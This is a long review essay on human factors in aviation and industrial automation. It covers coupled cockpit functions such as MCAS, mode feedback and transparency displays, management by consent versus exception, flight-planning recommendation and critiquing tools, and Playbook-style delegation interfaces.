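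Dekker and Woods have the stronger argument about recurrence. Nine years before the Lion Air crash, another 737 crashed after a powerful automatic function relied on one bad sensor while a second was available for comparison, so it is hard to call the Lion Air crash a one-off. But an ordinary remedy, comparing the two sensors, could have prevented all three accidents. These accidents cannot show how often coupling causes harm, because researchers chose them as examples and nobody has counted the tightly coupled systems that have worked without trouble.

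Redundant sensors mainly protect against bad inputs. They don't separate functions that share a switch, so a pilot who has to stop the trim motor for some other reason still loses the thumb switches.

### What coupling provides and what separation costs

Designers sometimes couple functions deliberately. Olson credits automated navigation and the flight management computer with substantial fuel savings. Together with other automatic controllers, they let airlines do without a navigator and a flight engineer. These benefits depend on connections, since a computer that plans an efficient descent is much more useful if it can also command the autopilot and the autothrottle. Automatic landing needs a link between height and engine power, the link that failed at Amsterdam.

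Some protection also depends on coupling. Several commenters on the FAA's proposed repairs wanted each flight control computer to use only its own angle-of-attack sensor, with the pilots switching computers if something went wrong. The FAA refused, explaining in the Federal Register that two separate computers could not compare sensor readings, so one bad reading could again set off MCAS. It added that the arrangement would probably increase the pilots' workload and might require them to react unreasonably fast.

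The 737 already shows how separation adds to a crew's work. Barshi and colleagues describe its instruments as "federated", meaning that the captain's displays use equipment on the left and the first officer's use equipment on the right. This stops a faulty sensor on one side from corrupting both sets of displays, but it leaves the pilots to work out which side is correct. The Lion Air crew had to try to do this while the control column was shaking and the first officer was struggling to find the checklist.

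Separate switches have similar drawbacks, so it would make little sense to separate everything. A pilot with four cutouts instead of one has to diagnose the problem to choose the right one, and may choose wrongly. Engineers also have more to test. Ten functions that switch on and off independently can produce 1,024 combinations, and engineers have to establish that the aircraft is safe in each one or prevent pilots from selecting it.

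A more modest rule would separate any function that can act against the operator from the equipment the operator needs to counteract it. Satcom Guru similarly argues that systems like MCAS should have an off switch. The earlier 737 wiring followed this rule for trim, with the drawback that the two cutout switches did different things.

Many people asked the FAA to restore the old wiring or add a dedicated switch for MCAS. The FAA declined both requests in the Federal Register, arguing that the new software would detect most faults and disable MCAS while leaving the pilots their thumb switches. The accident crews had no way to turn off MCAS and keep those switches working. The repaired aircraft has that setting, but the computer selects it. If the computer misses a fault, the pilots still have to use the shared cutout, trim with the wheel and, under the runaway stabilizer checklist, fly without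 the autopilot. The FAA considered this acceptable because the software now limits how far out of position the stabilizer can get, and the forces on the wheel were manageable in its tests.

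## Does it help to show operators what the automation is doing?

Separating coupled functions is costly and can create new hazards. Designers can instead leave the automation unchanged and improve what it lets operators see, hear or feel. This works well for helping pilots notice mode changes. Displays that explain the automation's goals and reasons have had more mixed results, and some have made operators perform worse.

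### A correct label that did not inform

As Turkish Airlines flight 1951 approached Amsterdam, the main flight displays read "RETARD", correctly showing that the autothrottle was in the mode that reduces power just before touchdown. *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis* (Amelink, 2010) quotes the Dutch Safety Board's finding that this label was the only indication or warning in the cockpit that referred to the incorrect mode. The Board added that the crew could not have understood the indications with the knowledge they had.

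To recognize that word as a warning, a pilot had to look at it, remember that the mode belongs at the very end of a landing, and notice that the aircraft was still almost 2,000 feet up. The data therefore had low observability, even though they were available.

Woods and Sarter report that telling pilots to watch the mode labels closely, or to call out each change, generally doesn't work. They also doubt that minor changes to the labels would help much, but this may be too pessimistic. *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) reports that putting a green border around the relevant values when the mode changes greatly reduces pilots' perceived workload and improves their situational awareness. A border only draws attention to the change, though, so the pilot still has to work out what the aircraft will do next.

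### What better feedback would show

Woods and Sarter set three requirements for new displays. The displays should make events and transitions stand out, because existing labels mostly show the current configuration. They should show what ought to happen next, and when. And they should let pilots spot an abnormal pattern at a glance, without reading and combining several values.

The moving map does most of this for an aircraft's horizontal route. For climbs and descents, Woods and Sarter suggest a *vertical profile display*, which would show the flight from the side. Suppose an airliner at 35,000 feet has to cross a waypoint at 10,000 feet. On a three-degree slope, it has to start descending about 79 nautical miles before the waypoint. If the descent never begins, a label showing that the autopilot is holding altitude remains correct past that point, so the label alone doesn't reveal the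 missed descent.

A profile display could draw the planned path as one line and the path the automation will fly as another. If nobody has given the autopilot a lower altitude, the planned line bends downwards and the other stays level. The pilot can see them separate well before the aircraft reaches the bend, without doing any arithmetic. A mark on the line could show where the next mode change will occur.

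Lee and Seppelt call this approach *representation aiding* in *Human Factors in Automation Design*. The designer arranges the data so that a visible pattern, such as two lines that should coincide, corresponds to a relationship the operator cares about.

Vertical displays are harder to design than maps, partly because they have to account for time as well as the aircraft's position in three dimensions. Height and speed also affect each other, as they did at Bangalore and Amsterdam. Amelink designed an approach display that shows this exchange of energy inside a "tunnel in the sky", which depicts the planned path as a tunnel ahead of the aircraft. In a preliminary evaluation, the energy information helped pilots fly the approach. Amelink expected it to change how they used the throttle and elevator, but not to improve their performance.

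### Signalling effort and limits

A profile display would not reveal silent compensation, because the aircraft stays on its path while the automation makes larger corrections to keep it there. Woods and Sarter therefore want one indication that the automation is having difficulty, for instance in turbulence, and another that it is taking extreme action or nearing the limit of its authority. They also want a warning when a pilot and an automatic system compete for control of the same surface, which is close to what happened at Nagoya.

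The simplest indication is an alarm that sounds when the automation's correction passes a fixed threshold. The invented autopilot from earlier can turn the control wheel by up to 20 degrees. Suppose ordinary turbulence calls for corrections of up to 8 degrees.

| Alarm threshold | Warning before the limit if the fault grows by 1° a minute | Warning if it grows by 10° a minute | Sounds in ordinary turbulence? |
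|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 15 minutes | 90 seconds | Yes |
| 10° | 10 minutes | 60 seconds | No |
| 18° | 2 minutes | 12 seconds | No |

The lowest threshold would produce so many false alarms that pilots would learn to ignore them, and the highest leaves almost no time to deal with the faster fault. Ten degrees seems a fair compromise only in smoother air, because 12-degree corrections in rougher air would also set off the alarm. On the China Airlines 747, an alarm set at 20 degrees would have sounded about half a minute before the autopilot reached its limit.

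Woods and Sarter recommend feedback that escalates gradually. One way to do this would be to estimate how much time is left:

*time to limit* = (*limit* − *present correction*) ÷ *rate at which the correction is growing*

At a correction of 10 degrees, the slow fault leaves ten minutes and the fast one leaves one minute. The system could signal the first quietly and the second urgently. Gusts push the correction back and forth without steadily increasing it, so averaging the rate over a minute or so would filter most of them out. But a longer averaging period would also delay the system's reaction to a sudden fault.

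The wording of a warning can also be graded. Sarter, in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, describes *likelihood alarms*, which tell the operator whether a failure is possible, probable or certain. These are better than on/off alarms at helping busy operators decide whether to interrupt their work.

Norman thought in 1989 that any competent programmer could make an autopilot report a growing correction. But the next fault would involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly. To handle faults in general, the automation would have to monitor its own monitoring, and Norman wrote that nobody knew how to build that.

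For a single well-understood function, though, displaying the automation's limits can work. Lee and Seppelt tested such a display for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead but can brake only moderately. The display combined the following distance in seconds, the time to a collision and the rate at which the gap was changing, and marked the limits of what the system could handle. Drivers detected failures faster and made better choices about when to use the system with this display than with the standard one.

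### Vibrations and lights

Most cockpit feedback requires pilots to look straight at it, and their eyes are already busy. Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested an alternative in an experiment published in 1999. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes the participants as 21 flight instructors who averaged more than 600 hours of flying. While flying a desktop simulator of a computerised airliner, they had to detect mode changes they had not commanded and watch for other events, such as nearby traffic.

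A third of the instructors had only the usual visual labels. Another third wore a wrist device that vibrated when the mode changed, and the rest had both. Those with labels alone noticed 83 percent of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. For most events, the instructors with the vibrating device responded about a second sooner. For one event, they took about two seconds, compared with five for those with labels alone.

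According to Sarter, vibration had the greatest advantage when pilots were busiest, and it did not make them worse at flying or detecting traffic. A vibration on the inner wrist meant one kind of mode change and one on the outer wrist meant another, and pilots confused them in only seven of 168 cases.

In 2001, Mark Nikolic and Sarter published a test of lights at the edge of the pilot's vision, using the same kind of task. One design was a more conspicuous version of the mode label, and the other was a strip of light along the bottom of both monitors. Pilots detected more mode changes with either design than with the standard labels, and performed their other tasks just as well. They mistook one colour for the other only once in 576 mode changes, but they still missed a considerable number of changes.

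A follow-up study offered a partial explanation. People detected far fewer of the lights against a moving background of similar colours, which modern cockpit displays usually have. Ohio State University reports that pilots also sometimes missed the vibration when using the arm receiving it for something else, and that the normal shaking of a cockpit might mask it.

These experiments are good evidence that pilots miss mode changes partly because of how the cockpit presents them, but weaker evidence that such cues would prevent automation surprises. The instructors knew that uncommanded changes would occur and that they were supposed to detect them, whereas an airline pilot may go for hours without expecting one. The cues also meet only the first of Woods and Sarter's requirements. A pilot who feels a vibration knows that something has changed, but may not know what the aircraft will do as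 a result.

### Showing the automation's goals and reasons

More recent research goes beyond mode changes to *automation transparency*. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, point out that the term has two opposite meanings. In computer networking and remote-controlled robotics, users can work through a transparent system without noticing it. Skraaning and colleagues argue that Boeing deliberately made MCAS transparent in this sense. In human factors research, transparency means that the operator can see what the automation is doing and why.

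Many experiments follow a model that divides this information into three levels. Suppose a program recommends a drone for a search. At the first level, the display shows which drone the program would send and where. The second level adds the reasons, for example that this drone is the fastest available. The third adds the expected result and how uncertain it is.

The most realistic tests were three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed operating crews in a full nuclear control-room simulator (*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, 2019). The first two concerned automation of individual plant components, such as controllers and protective devices. The researchers showed automatic activity next to the components on the operators' displays, added displays for monitoring the controllers and programs, and gave some information by voice.

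In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures, including starting up a cold plant. Two extra displays showed which step it was on, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, summarise the results:

| Effect of transparency on | Component automation (experiments 1 and 2) | Procedure automation (experiment 3) |
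|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | No difference in the first, better in the second | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Detecting deviations in the plant | Better | Worse |
| Achieving the task's goals | Better | No difference |

In the second experiment, situation awareness improved when the spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators in the third experiment couldn't watch the plant and the automation at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. This is plausible, but the third experiment differed from the first two in both the kind of automation and where the information appeared, so we can't tell from it which difference made the benefit disappear.

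### What the reviews found

Van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 papers and found 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. They concluded that transparency tends to help, without adding to workload, when people evaluate the automation's proposals or supervise it and step in when necessary. In three of the studies with proposals, transparency made people better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones, and no study found that it made them worse. Some participants responded faster with transparency and others more slowly.

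Nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness. Some found an improvement and others found no effect. Only two found a higher workload. The benefits were unclear when participants only watched the automation, partly because these studies seldom gave them a task that researchers could score. Twelve of the studies used non-experts, typically students or members of the public. The smallest study had ten participants.

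Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, statistically combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency could still have an effect, because a benefit in some tasks can disappear in an average across all of them. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues instead looked at the direction of the results in each kind of task. Skraaning and colleagues add that researchers using the three-level model have put the same kind of information at different levels, so two displays at the same nominal level may have little in common.

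Later experiments suggest that information helps most when the operator can use it to make a decision. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that more information improved performance only when the system also recommended a decision. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), greater transparency led people to decide faster and check the automation less. Checking less saves time if the automation is right, but it could also let errors through.

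### When more information makes things worse

The least favourable result comes from a US Army study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-four Army aviators performed four computer tasks at once, and an automatic system could take over some of the work based on a model of their workload. The display showed the system's state and its reasons in some sessions but not in others. The researchers also varied whether the system needed the aviator's agreement before taking over.

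Compared with the opaque display, the transparent display increased the aviators' workload and made them worse at multitasking, monitoring the equipment, understanding the situation and predicting what would happen next. By the researchers' measure of effect size, the display accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in the workload results and about 29 percent for understanding and prediction, both substantial effects. Transparency did not significantly increase trust. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with explanations on demand or only at certain stages of a flight.

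That recommendation goes further than one laboratory task can support, but the result makes sense. In the studies where the automation made proposals, its reasons helped participants decide what to do. The Army aviators already had several tasks, and reading about the automation competed with those tasks.

Qantas flight 32 shows how bad this competition can become. On 4 November 2010, an engine on the Airbus A380 broke apart after takeoff from Singapore, and the debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, describe how the crew spent more than 90 minutes responding to alerts about the fuel, brakes, hydraulics, electrical supply and flight controls. The alerts often called for actions the crew had already taken, while a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of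 balance.

Eventually the crew set the list aside and asked which systems still worked. Only then could they plan the emergency landing, which succeeded. The alerts reported the failures one by one, so the crew had to put together the overall picture themselves. Woods and Sarter warn that designers produce displays like this when they add a new indication for each problem as it arises. They recommend designing the signals as a set and testing them in situations where several compete for the crew's attention.

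### Seeing a mistake without being able to correct it

Even an ideal display does not let operators adjust the automation if they have no control for doing so. If a profile display shows ten minutes ahead that the automation will start the descent too late, a pilot whose only control over the automation is the disconnect button still has to take over the whole descent. But the warning makes the takeover easier, because the pilot has time to prepare and the aircraft is still on its path.

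Most transparency experiments can't show how much finer control would add. In the studies with proposals, participants typically accepted or rejected a plan, or chose between plans, so a participant who agreed with most of a plan generally had no way to keep that part and change the rest. In the monitoring studies, participants did not have to intervene at all. One model of human-machine teamwork treats directability as a requirement alongside observability and predictability, but van de Merwe and colleagues found no experiment based on it that met their criteria.

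## Should the machine propose or check?

A machine can propose a plan for a person to accept or reject, act on its own answer unless somebody stops it, or look for mistakes while the person solves the problem. How the work is divided affects which mistakes the person notices and how much of a good solution is kept when one part of it is wrong.

### Approving and vetoing

Under *management by consent*, automation works towards goals people have set, but needs their agreement before it starts a new phase or takes certain critical steps. Under *management by exception*, it does everything the job requires unless somebody objects. Both definitions come from *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA guide (Billings, 1991). Its example of consent is the Airbus A320, which does not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enables it. Other flight management systems of the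 time could fly a whole programmed route unless the pilots changed it.

Billings saw advantages in consent because newer aircraft could fly for hours with very little for the pilots to do. A pilot who has to enable each phase stays involved, knows what the system is about to do and has a chance to stop it. But the consent has to be informed, and Billings thought researchers still had to find out how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. Adding tasks just to keep pilots busy would not work, because pilots resent and find ways around tasks that only show they are still there.

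The airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* strongly preferred management by consent, most often because it left them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when they were short of time, had a heavy workload or were doing a less critical task.

### Agreeing without seeing the conflict

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether pilots can give informed consent to actions proposed by automation. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents, responding to air traffic control clearances and deciding whether to let the automation carry out its proposed actions. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or intervene.

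Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish two types of conflict. In a *goal conflict*, the clearance itself is the problem. It may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an *implementation conflict*, the clearance is acceptable, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries it out in an undesirable way. The runway change that also deletes altitude restrictions is an example of the automation doing more than the pilot expects.

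The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback and the difficulty of predicting what the system will do.

In Olson (1999), *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, a dissertation on the same problem, pilots with high trust in air traffic control were worse at detecting conflicts. Low trust in the automation was also associated with poor detection, which is surprising because a suspicious pilot would seem more likely to check. Nor did detection improve steadily with experience. Olson reports that pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their current aircraft were the least likely to notice inappropriate behaviour by a system that handled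 digital clearances. They may have forgotten some of their initial training without yet having enough experience to make up for it.

All the pilots in the 2001 experiment worked by consent, so the results don't show that exception would have been safer. A pilot who fails to notice a conflict when asked for approval would probably not veto the same action under exception either. The results do show that an approval step is a weak safeguard if the person can't tell what will happen once they approve. They also raise a problem with the survey's finding that pilots prefer exception when busy. Busy pilots are poor at checking proposals, and exception depends on them to notice a problem without being asked.

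### One answer for a whole plan

Consent can also fail when the pilot does notice the conflict. If a proposed route has ten legs, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being acceptable, the whole route will be acceptable only about 60 percent of the time. Nearly four-fifths of the unacceptable routes will have exactly one bad leg. With those routes, a pilot whose only buttons are "accept" and "reject" must either fly the bad leg or discard nine good ones.

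This is all-or-nothing control, even though the pilot has not disconnected anything. A pilot who has too little time to make another plan has a reason to accept a route with a known flaw.

Designers could ask for approval one leg at a time, much as Billings suggested doing at each phase of the flight. The pilot could then reject leg seven and keep the rest. But ten requests are more of a nuisance than one, and more likely to get an automatic "yes". The legs may also depend on each other, so approving each one separately doesn't guarantee a sensible route. A pilot who can edit the plan avoids some of these problems, provided the computer recalculates the fuel and arrival time after each change.

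### Waiting for an exception

Management by exception removes the repeated requests. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces the idea to industrial managers such as Frederick Taylor, who recommended in 1911 that an assistant pick out the unusually good and bad results before a report reached the manager. In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed a similar approach to air traffic control, in which aircraft would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from each other, and controllers would step in only when necessary.

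No such system existed, so Dekker and Woods taught its proposed rules to working controllers, pilots and dispatchers (the airline staff who plan and follow flights from the ground). The participants then worked through invented incidents together, including communication failures, thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure.

If the controllers stepped in early, they had little evidence that the aircraft needed help, and taking control would add to their work and reduce the traffic the airspace could handle. If they waited for better evidence, they had to take over when the situation might already be deteriorating. A computer that flagged exceptions did not solve this problem, because its designers had to choose a threshold, and Dekker and Woods found that such thresholds typically trigger a flag too early or too late.

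Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an exception. Two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly in the traffic, which a computer can detect by measuring distances. The controller needs to intervene only if the crews are not dealing with it, or soon won't be able to, and that is much harder to measure. Steelworkers had a related problem when plants introduced automatic process control. According to a 1976 report that Dekker and Woods cite, supervisors could not tell how their actions would interfere with the automatic corrections, and often let disturbances grow.

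The incidents were imaginary, so they show what choices controllers would face but not how often they would choose badly. But the dilemma doesn't seem to depend on the details of the proposed system. Anyone who supervises by exception has to choose between intervening early, when taking over is easier, and waiting for better evidence.

### Three versions of a flight-planning tool

People may judge a problem differently once they have seen a machine's answer, even if they are free to ignore it. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested this with 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The pilots had to decide how an aircraft should respond to bad weather in four cases. They used one of three versions of a computer tool, with ten pilots assigned to each version.

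In the *sketching* version, pilots drew a route by clicking waypoints on a weather map, and the computer calculated the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes. The *constraints* version added a search function. Pilots set the worst turbulence and precipitation they would accept, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits. The *automatic* version had both functions and recommended a route as soon as it detected a problem. Its default limits were no turbulence and no precipitation.

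The pilots could change or ignore any recommendation, so they did not have to accept or reject a plan as a whole. But the search function treated the weather forecast as certain, a serious flaw that led it to rate a route as safe if it passed just clear of a storm's predicted position.

| Number of pilots, out of ten per version | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
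| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 3: worked out more than one type of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In the first case, a flight from Portland, Oregon, all 30 pilots went north of a line of thunderstorms. Most of those with a search function took the computer's route, which turned back towards the destination close to the forecast storm. Six of the ten sketchers stayed farther north. To draw a route, they had to zoom in on the waypoint where the route could turn and choose the next leg. There they saw how close the shorter leg came to the storm, and several wondered what would happen if the storm moved. The other pilots mostly looked at the finished route on a national map, where it seemed fine.

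This case showed that drawing a route made pilots think about uncertainty. Both routes were reasonable, so it did not show that either group had planned badly. The researchers had not predicted this result for this case, and admitted that they had overlooked the uncertain weather, much as the pilots who received a recommendation had.

In the second case, pilots without a search function more often chose the worse route. On a flight from Oakland, California, four of the ten sketchers went south of a storm, into headwinds. Their routes used about 3 percent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than going north. Three of the sketchers never looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots with a search function, 19 went north.

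### When the recommendation was poor

Layton and colleagues designed the third case, a flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas, to make the search function fail. With its default limits, the function recommended an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow and merge. A western route was safer, but the computer offered it only if the pilot allowed light turbulence and precipitation. The automatic version showed every pilot the poor route at the start, and four of the ten chose it, as did three pilots with the constraints version and one with the sketching version.

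These numbers are small, and Layton and colleagues report no significance test for this choice. If five of the 20 pilots in the sketching and automatic groups would have chosen the poor route with either version, random assignment would still split them four to one, or more unevenly, about 30 percent of the time. The case therefore suggests that recommendations can mislead experts, but it does not establish how much.

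It is more informative about how pilots came to accept the route. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out more than one type of route rather than simply doing what the computer recommended. Several of them created the western route, saw that the forecast showed moderate turbulence in its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They saw no other good option, so they went back to the eastern route without examining the danger from its storms in the same way. One pilot who did this said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

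Drawing the route by hand did not always prevent such mistakes. One sketcher drew the poor eastern route without any recommendation, choosing one waypoint at a time and never comparing complete routes. Another drew a route so far around the storms that the aircraft would have used 24 percent more fuel than on the western route.

The same research group repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993, in a report also titled *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*). In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) discuss the dispatchers and the 30 pilots together and conclude that a recommendation given early in a person's own evaluation can affect both how they assess the situation and which solution they choose. When the computer's model is incomplete, this can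 strongly influence the person to make a poor decision, so leaving the final decision to a human is not a reliable safeguard against gaps in the model.

It is less clear that delaying the recommendation would help. In the third case, pilots who had to ask the computer for a route chose the poor one almost as often as pilots who received it unasked. In the first case, both groups were equally likely to take the computer's route. These results fit the idea that seeing a finished route influences pilots more than whether they asked for it.

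Olson cites the 1994 study as evidence that automation can limit a pilot's authority when its decisions are too complex to check. Olson says pilots "often" followed the tool's risky suggestions. Seven of the 20 pilots with a search function did so, but only in the one case designed to expose the tool's weakness. In the other three cases, every plan the pilots chose was acceptable.

A recommendation can also reflect a different trade-off from the one the person would make. In the fourth case, going north around an isolated storm near Dallas saved three minutes and 368 pounds of fuel compared with going south. A third of the pilots still went south, because the storm was moving northeast and might grow. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to tell which pilots were right, and concluded that pilots need tools to create their own plans even when the computer offers one.

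They also suggested that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to compare the two. They warned that pilots might then consider only those two routes and miss a better one. They also suggested that the computer warn pilots whose chosen route came too close to a developing storm, in which case it would be checking the pilot's plan.

### A critic in the blood bank

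A *critiquing system* lets the person solve the problem and comments when it detects a mistake. Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues, including Philip Smith from the flight-planning studies, tested one with hospital laboratory technologists. They published the results in 1999 as *Interactive critiquing as a form of decision support*.

The technologists had to identify antibodies in a patient's blood. This matters before a transfusion because antibodies can attack donated red cells that carry the matching antigens, or surface markers. A technologist mixes the patient's serum with several samples of red cells whose antigens are known. If a sample carries antigens P and Q and reacts, the patient may have antibodies to either. If another sample carries Q and R and does not react, the technologist can usually rule out antibodies to Q and R, which leaves P. Real cases involve many more antigens, and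 some antibodies react so weakly that a missing reaction is little evidence of their absence.

The technologists marked their conclusions on the screen as they worked, so the software could track their reasoning. In the example above, it could warn them as soon as somebody ruled out P, before that mistake affected the rest of the analysis. By contrast, the expert system that Roth, Bennett and Woods studied directed the diagnosis while the technician supplied data.

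Technologists with the critic made fewer wrong identifications than a comparison group using the same software with the critic switched off. They also did better in a case that the software's knowledge did not fully cover. This is encouraging because the flight-planning tool had caused the most trouble in such cases. When a critic's knowledge does not cover a step, it can simply show no comment, and the person can still rely on their own reasoning.

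But neither line of research directly compared critics with recommendations. The flight-planning studies had no critic, and the comparison group in the blood bank had no machine recommendations. The tasks and professions also differed. Together, the studies show that a recommendation can mislead and that a critic can help, but not that critics are generally better than recommendations.

### What a critic needs

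A critic that lacks knowledge can still raise bad objections. If the flight-planning search were turned into a critic with the same default limits, it would object to the safer western route, because that route passes through turbulence, but not to the poor eastern one, because it treats the forecast as certain. A pilot who had drawn the western route unaided might then abandon it. Missing knowledge does less harm in a critic than in a planner only if the critic's existing rules are sound or the person feels free to overrule them.

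Even sound rules can produce a lot of unnecessary interruptions. Suppose people make a mistake in one decision out of 100, and a critic flags 90 percent of mistakes but also 5 percent of correct decisions. In 2,000 decisions, people would make 20 mistakes. The critic would flag 18 of them, along with 99 correct decisions, so only about 15 percent of its warnings would be justified. A technologist at a bench may have time to read every warning, but a pilot in a busy descent might learn to dismiss them.

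An objection is most useful before the person builds on the mistake, but the person may be concentrating on something else at that moment. Antibody identification suits a critic because the work has explicit steps, the software can monitor each one, and the person can usually undo a step before it affects the patient. Flying often lacks these conditions. An undated project description, *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness*, presents a prototype in which automation "looks over the shoulder" of the pilot and steps in when needed. Such a system has to infer what the pilot intends, and if it acts on a wrong guess, it becomes another source of automation surprises.

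A critic also gives up most of the labour saving of automation, because somebody still has to know how to solve the problem and do it. This keeps the person in practice for when the software fails. But it rules critics out for jobs that people can't do unaided, such as landing in visibility too poor to see the runway. Critics are also a poor substitute for an automated search when there are too many possible solutions to compare by hand. In the second flight-planning case, a critic could have flagged the headwinds to the south, but the pilot would still have had to find a good route to the north.

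## Can operators delegate in as much detail as they choose?

Woods and Sarter wanted something between a machine critic, which leaves the whole job to the person, and an automatic planner, which gives the person a finished answer to judge. Sometimes, they wrote, users may want very detailed control of one portion of a problem, including which decisions the machine makes and in what order. At other times, users may want only to make a general correction to a solution in progress. In both cases, the machine keeps working on the rest.

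Suppose a pilot's computer has planned a route around a storm, but one leg is rough. The pilot could make a detailed correction by rerouting that leg through a named waypoint, or a general one by telling the computer to stay at least 40 miles from the storm. Either way, the computer would work out the new headings, fuel and arrival time. Woods and Sarter saw this kind of delegation as the great potential advantage of computing power, because it frees people from "mundane legwork" and leaves them the important decisions. They also thought it was hard to build, because designers have to work out through repeated analysis which kinds of intervention make sense to users, and the answer depends on the users' goals, the situation and the machine.

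### Calling a play

The best-known attempt is Playbook, a family of interfaces that Christopher Miller and colleagues developed, mainly for unmanned military vehicles. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) modelled it on how people delegate to each other, and specifically on a sports team's playbook. A captain who calls a play names a goal and a range of acceptable ways to reach it, and the players work out the details. The call takes a second or two because everyone learned the plays beforehand.

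To take part, a machine needs what Miller and Parasuraman call a shared task model, a hierarchy that breaks each task into subtasks and lists alternative ways of doing them. The operator gives instructions in terms of these tasks, and the planning software uses the same tasks to build a plan.

In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller describes a prototype for planning the missions of unmanned combat aircraft. The operator first chooses one of three plays, such as "Airfield Denial", and must then supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, usually by clicking on a map. The operator can then press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the software. The task model specifies that such a mission has an approach, an attack and a return, and perhaps an attack on air defences as well. The software fills in these phases and assigns the aircraft. A complete plan for several aircraft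 can take as few as five selections.

An operator who wants more control can open any part of the plan. Opening the approach phase shows a template of a takeoff followed by one or more flights between points, either in formation or dispersed. The operator can choose the formation, limit the altitude after takeoff or pick particular aircraft, and can hand the unfinished plan back to the software at any point. If the software can't meet all the instructions, for example because the targets are too far away for the fuel on board, it reports that it has no workable plan.

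Miller lists five kinds of instruction that a supervisor might give:

- a goal to achieve
- a full or partial plan to follow
- actions or states to avoid
- actions or states to include
- a policy, meaning a set of priorities for choosing between outcomes

The combat aircraft prototype handled only plans and things to include. Miller thought adding things to avoid would be a fairly small change, but it is important for partial correction. The pilot with the rough leg may not care where the aircraft goes as long as it avoids that leg. Without a way to say so, the pilot has to find an acceptable detour and enter its waypoints.

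A policy is useful when the supervisor has to give instructions before anyone knows what will happen. It gives each kind of outcome a value, and the software compares plans by adding up the values. Suppose a policy assigns one penalty point to each minute of delay and five to each mile of turbulence. A smooth route that is ten minutes late gets 10 points, and a punctual route with three miles of turbulence gets 15, so the software chooses the late one. In the flight-planning experiments, pilots disagreed about whether a small saving in time and fuel was worth the risk that a storm might grow. With a policy, each pilot could have told the computer how to make that trade-off before it searched for a route, but would still have had to put a number on the risk.

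### One mission at three levels of detail

*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) describes a simpler mission called "Overfly target", in which an aircraft with a suitable sensor must fly close enough to a target to photograph it. The operator can command this mission at three levels.

| Level | What the operator commands | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
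| Whole mission | "Overfly target" | Which aircraft to use, how to get it airborne, its route and how to take the pictures |
| Stages | "Achieve airborne", then "Fly to target", then "Photograph target" | How to carry out each stage, including the route |
| Single movements | "Fly to waypoint", once for each point on the route | How to fly to each point |

Operators can also mix the levels. Suppose an operator has just learned of heavy icing over a ridge on the way to the target. The operator commands the whole mission, opens only the "Fly to target" stage and puts one waypoint west of the ridge. The software still chooses the aircraft, plans the rest of the route and arranges the photographs.

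The task hierarchy shows the operator where the route sits in the plan, but not everything that depends on it. Flying west of the ridge takes longer and uses more fuel, which might rule out the aircraft that the software first picked. The correction is therefore safe only if the software rechecks the whole plan and tells the operator what else has changed. Otherwise the operator may be surprised, like the Boeing 757 crews who lost their altitude restrictions.

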